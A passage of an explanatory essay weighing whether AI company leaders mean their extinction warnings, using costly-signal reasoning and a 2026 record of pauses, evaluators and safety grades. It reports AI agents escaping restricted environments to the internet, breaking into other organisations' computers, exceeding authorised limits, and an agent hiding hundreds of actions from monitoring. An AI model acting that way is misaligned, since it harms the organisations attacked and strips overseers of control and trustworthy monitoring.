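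However, the companies were mostly worried about risks to themselves. When the researchers read 444 statements from 50 companies, the most common subjects were legal trouble and competition. This study would count a company's warning to investors about the cost of new AI rules, but Saeri's would not, because that cost is not among the 24 risks. Many of the statements were also too general to be much use to investors.

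Ordinary companies tend to name the dangers that could reduce their own profits and leave out those that would fall mainly on the public. Amodei and Altman, by contrast, warn about loss of control, a danger of the second kind. Their warnings are too unusual to dismiss as standard corporate language. Even the listed developers of general-purpose AI, which have the same investors to impress, seldom mention misalignment in their formal documents. Anthropic's prospectus was highly unusual in referring explicitly to existential risk. Only four of the world's 100 largest companies had acknowledged that AI might develop capabilities dangerous enough to cause mass harm.

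## Whether the companies act on their warnings

A company head can warn of extinction without giving up much. One who means it should also be willing to sacrifice something, such as weeks of training, a profitable release, or the power to keep bad news private. A leader who warns only for publicity is likely to avoid such sacrifices or keep them small. A leader who wants to slow down but fears rivals is likely to make small sacrifices alone and offer larger ones if the others join.

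### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can be useful between people who want the same outcome, as when two firms that both hope to slow down tell each other so. It is much less useful when the speaker gains from being believed.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can convince people when words don't. Every job applicant will say he is able, and an employer can't check this directly. But if able people find a degree easier to earn, they may be the only ones who think the higher salary it brings is worth the effort. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the student learned nothing useful. This makes the degree a *costly signal*, and Scott Alexander thinks warnings of extinction are costly signals too.

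To apply this to AI with invented figures, suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to an insincere firm because it makes hiring and lobbying easier. A sincere firm would pay up to $5 billion for a pause because it also cares about lowering the risk. The table shows what each firm would do at three prices for a pause.

| Cost of the pause | Insincere firm | Sincere firm | What a pause tells outsiders |
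|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Pauses and gains $900 million | Pauses and gains $4.9 billion | Nothing |
| $2 billion | Carries on, since it would lose $1 billion | Pauses and gains $3 billion | The firm is sincere |
| $8 billion | Carries on, since it would lose $7 billion | Carries on, since it would lose $3 billion | Neither firm pauses |

If a firm's AI has just attacked another company, customers and prosecutors are watching, and a reputation for caution might be worth $3 billion to the firm. Even an insincere firm would then pay for the $2 billion pause, so pausing after an accident is weak evidence of sincerity. A sincere firm might refuse the same pause if its rivals carried on, because pausing alone may lower the risk so little that the firm would pay only $1.5 billion for it. Refusing to pause alone is therefore weak evidence of insincerity.

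*Safety washing*, a term derived from "greenwashing", means claiming concern for safety without taking matching action. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that models' scores on many safety tests rise with their general ability. A company can therefore also safety-wash by presenting a more powerful model as a safer one without having done any extra safety work.

### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

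On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on models meant for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety.

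OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the internet relies on. OpenAI repaired its defences and resumed training on 1 October.

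OpenAI evidently did real security work during the second pause, so it would be unfair to call the pause safety washing. But its agents keep breaking into other people's computers, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by them. Any company with that problem would have to fix it, whatever it thought about extinction.

The direct cost of both pauses was probably modest. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips stood idle, so suppose it was 100,000 chips that would each rent for $3 an hour. Leaving them idle would cost $7.2 million a day, or about $79 million over 11 days and $101 million over two weeks. The true figure could be several times higher, or much lower if OpenAI used the chips to serve customers or do safety research. The time OpenAI lost to its rivals mattered more, but outsiders can't estimate that loss with any confidence.

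In late September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This was probably OpenAI's most expensive step, since it gave up sales and gave Anthropic a chance to win over its customers. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra business that a better model would have brought. A selfish company might also have withheld the model, just as a carmaker would delay a car with faulty brakes to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI was already dealing with angry senators and a hacked company.

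### Anthropic's restraint and its speed

In early April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, then its most powerful model, to only a handful of trusted organisations. It feared that criminals could use the model to find weaknesses in software, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The limited release came months before the summer's hacking disclosures. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it also avoided blame for any attacks that a wider release would have made possible. The lost sales are hard to estimate because nobody outside the company knows what Mythos would have earned or whether Anthropic had enough chips to offer it widely.

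Other restrictions that year don't count as voluntary. The US government stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos to foreigners between 12 and 30 June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, before releasing it publicly on 9 July.

After its own models had hacked into three organisations, Anthropic halted outside tests of their hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic described these measures in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. They seem to have been less disruptive than OpenAI's pauses, because other training continued. Stopping the kind of test that had just gone wrong was also an obvious precaution.

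Meanwhile Anthropic was speeding up. From mid-August to late October METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of model ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

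Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, so at least one of these training runs was probably under way as he wrote. In his defence, he had asked for a coordinated slowdown, and nobody had yet agreed on one.

METR's second report that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more awkward for the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the point at which AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and says it looks as if the company has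 crossed it. METR also thought that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration overall, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The delay to Anthropic's next main training run, which Amodei announced at the end of November, may have cost the company more than its summer pauses did. If the new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year (an invented figure), a six-week delay would postpone about $1.2 billion of sales, which is enough to be informative in the example above. Anthropic had already sold its shares, and no accident had just happened, though METR's report had put the company under some pressure. But outsiders can't tell whether the run would have been ready to start on time, and if engineers needed the delay for other reasons, it cost nothing extra.

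### Whether the evaluators have arrived

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October, 33 days after the promise. Six people from METR now have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object when it does.

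Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Accenture's reported $1 billion is a small part of its annual revenue of about $70 billion, but its staff on the project may still want the contract to continue.

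Under Anthropic's earlier arrangement with METR, which produced the November reports, METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that publicly explaining the speed-up in AI R&D would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible and both favor redaction, so the redactions are little evidence of which mattered more to him.

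OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. It chose four organisations, whose tasks OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out:

- Apollo Research will check whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work.
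- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The posts are temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but says the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. Apollo's staff may publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

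Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which will not reassure employees who want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

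OpenAI also had outside reasons to act. California had just sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 in which it lost control of its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its duties under the White House accord. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise.

The terms are still better than in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6. An October report by METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, shows why deeper access is useful. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the two groups found that an agent inside OpenAI could keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

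The table sets out the companies' main safety steps of 2026, with what prompted each and what it probably cost.

| Step | What prompted it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April | Its own tests of the model | Unknown, possibly large |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Perhaps $100 million in idle chips, plus lost time |
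| Anthropic pauses risky environments and outside hacking tests, August | Break-ins by its own models | Probably small |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, September | A model's escape to the internet | Perhaps $80 million in idle chips, plus lost time |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failed internal tests | Unknown, probably its largest |
| Anthropic admits METR's team, October | Amodei's promise | Little money, some loss of secrecy |
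| OpenAI admits four organisations, November | Altman's promise, the accord and a lawsuit | Little money, less loss of secrecy |
| Anthropic delays its main training run, November | No accident, though METR had just reported | Perhaps $1 billion in postponed sales |

### Promises that lapsed

A company's promise to pause development requires no sacrifice until the conditions for pausing are met. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

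The change follows from the belief that stopping alone is useless. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to make a long halt under it, and within nine months METR thought the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold in the new policy. The old and new thresholds differ, so we can't say that the old promise would have stopped Anthropic by now. In the same month that it withdrew the promise, Anthropic did give up business on principle, when its break with the Defense Department put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. That is good evidence that the company will give up revenue for some of its principles, though this one had little to do with extinction.

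OpenAI made its clearest promise of resources in July 2023, when it pledged to set aside, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for a new team to work on controlling superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. This is hard to blame on competition, because OpenAI had already decided how much computing power it could spare and then apparently didn't provide it.

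OpenAI disbanded another small team, which worked on the company's mission, in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic that week. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because a company can move the people elsewhere. To tell whether safety work had shrunk, an outsider would have to know how many people and chips were assigned to it before and after, and the companies rarely publish such numbers.

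### xAI, Google DeepMind and the graders

Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below a limit they had set. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety policy and published it that August. In July it released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and researchers at rival companies complained. In January 2026, after users had got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, xAI tightened its restrictions, but only under pressure from the public and regulators. Musk didn't announce any pause at xAI when he endorsed Amodei's essay.

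Google DeepMind has a fuller safety policy but has also been late to publish safety information, which came out weeks after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News. Such talks are hard to judge from outside, because a company would take part whether it wanted to slow down or only wanted to learn its rivals' plans.

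Two organisations have graded the companies. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to award letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies manage risk. NDTV and the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported the 2026 grades.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
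|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% | C |
| Meta | D | 22% | D+ |
| xAI | D | 18% | F |

The institute has long wanted to slow AI down, so it is likely to grade strictly. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and xAI lowest, which makes the institute's ranking more believable than its exact grades. xAI didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey, and a company that discloses little may get a lower grade than its practices deserve. The panel also considered matters other than extinction. Krishan (2026) points out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the panel criticised top-ranked Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

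The panel judged all nine companies it graded in 2026 "entirely inadequate" at preventing an existential catastrophe. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop at a certain level of danger. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes the evaluators as calling this "moving the goalposts". The panel published its grades in July, so they do not account for the pauses of August and September.

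A leader's warnings are a poor predictor of his company's grade. Musk has warned for longer than most of his rivals, yet xAI did worse than Meta, whose head mostly plays down the danger. If Musk believes his warnings, as his long record suggests, a leader's fear is not enough to make his company careful.

### Insincerity, weakness of will or the race

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that the companies warn about superintelligence but keep racing to build it. The people who run them may not mean their warnings, may mean them but give in to temptation, or may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

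Weakness of will could explain why some companies don't act on their warnings, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets. A smoker can sincerely want to quit and still keep putting it off. A founder with employees to pay, investors to please and a rival about to launch a new model could put off safety commitments in the same way. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. OpenAI may have failed to fulfill its 20% pledge for this reason, but possibly nobody meant to keep it.

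Company heads who mean their warnings but doubt their own resolve should welcome arrangements that take the decision away from them, such as an outside body with the power to halt a training run. Insincere leaders would resist such arrangements. Amodei has asked for a law that would let public agencies block his models, which is some evidence that he is sincere, though weak evidence while Washington is unlikely to pass it. So far, none of the evaluators' published terms gives them the power to stop anything.

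A company that believes stopping alone is useless has an excuse for refusing a long pause, but not for refusing steps that give its rivals no advantage. Evaluators bound by confidentiality could read OpenAI's Slack messages without telling Google anything. Anthropic could publish how much it spends on safety, which its draft prospectus left out. If a company keeps refusing such steps, its leader can't plausibly blame the race. Anthropic's redactions are easier to excuse, because the missing evidence might have helped a competitor.

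The best evidence of a leader's sincerity would be how their company behaves once its rivals have verifiably slowed down. A leader who kept going only for fear of stopping alone should then slow down quickly too, while an insincere one would probably find another reason to continue. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of this. If evaluators confirm the delay, the other companies can either hold back their own training runs or use the time to catch up.

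Internal records would also help. Minutes written before each pause might show whether executives discussed the danger or the press coverage, and what they expected to lose by pausing. Figures on computing power would show whether safety research got a larger share after the warnings and what the companies used their chips for during the pauses. California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's records public, as Musk's lawsuit did.
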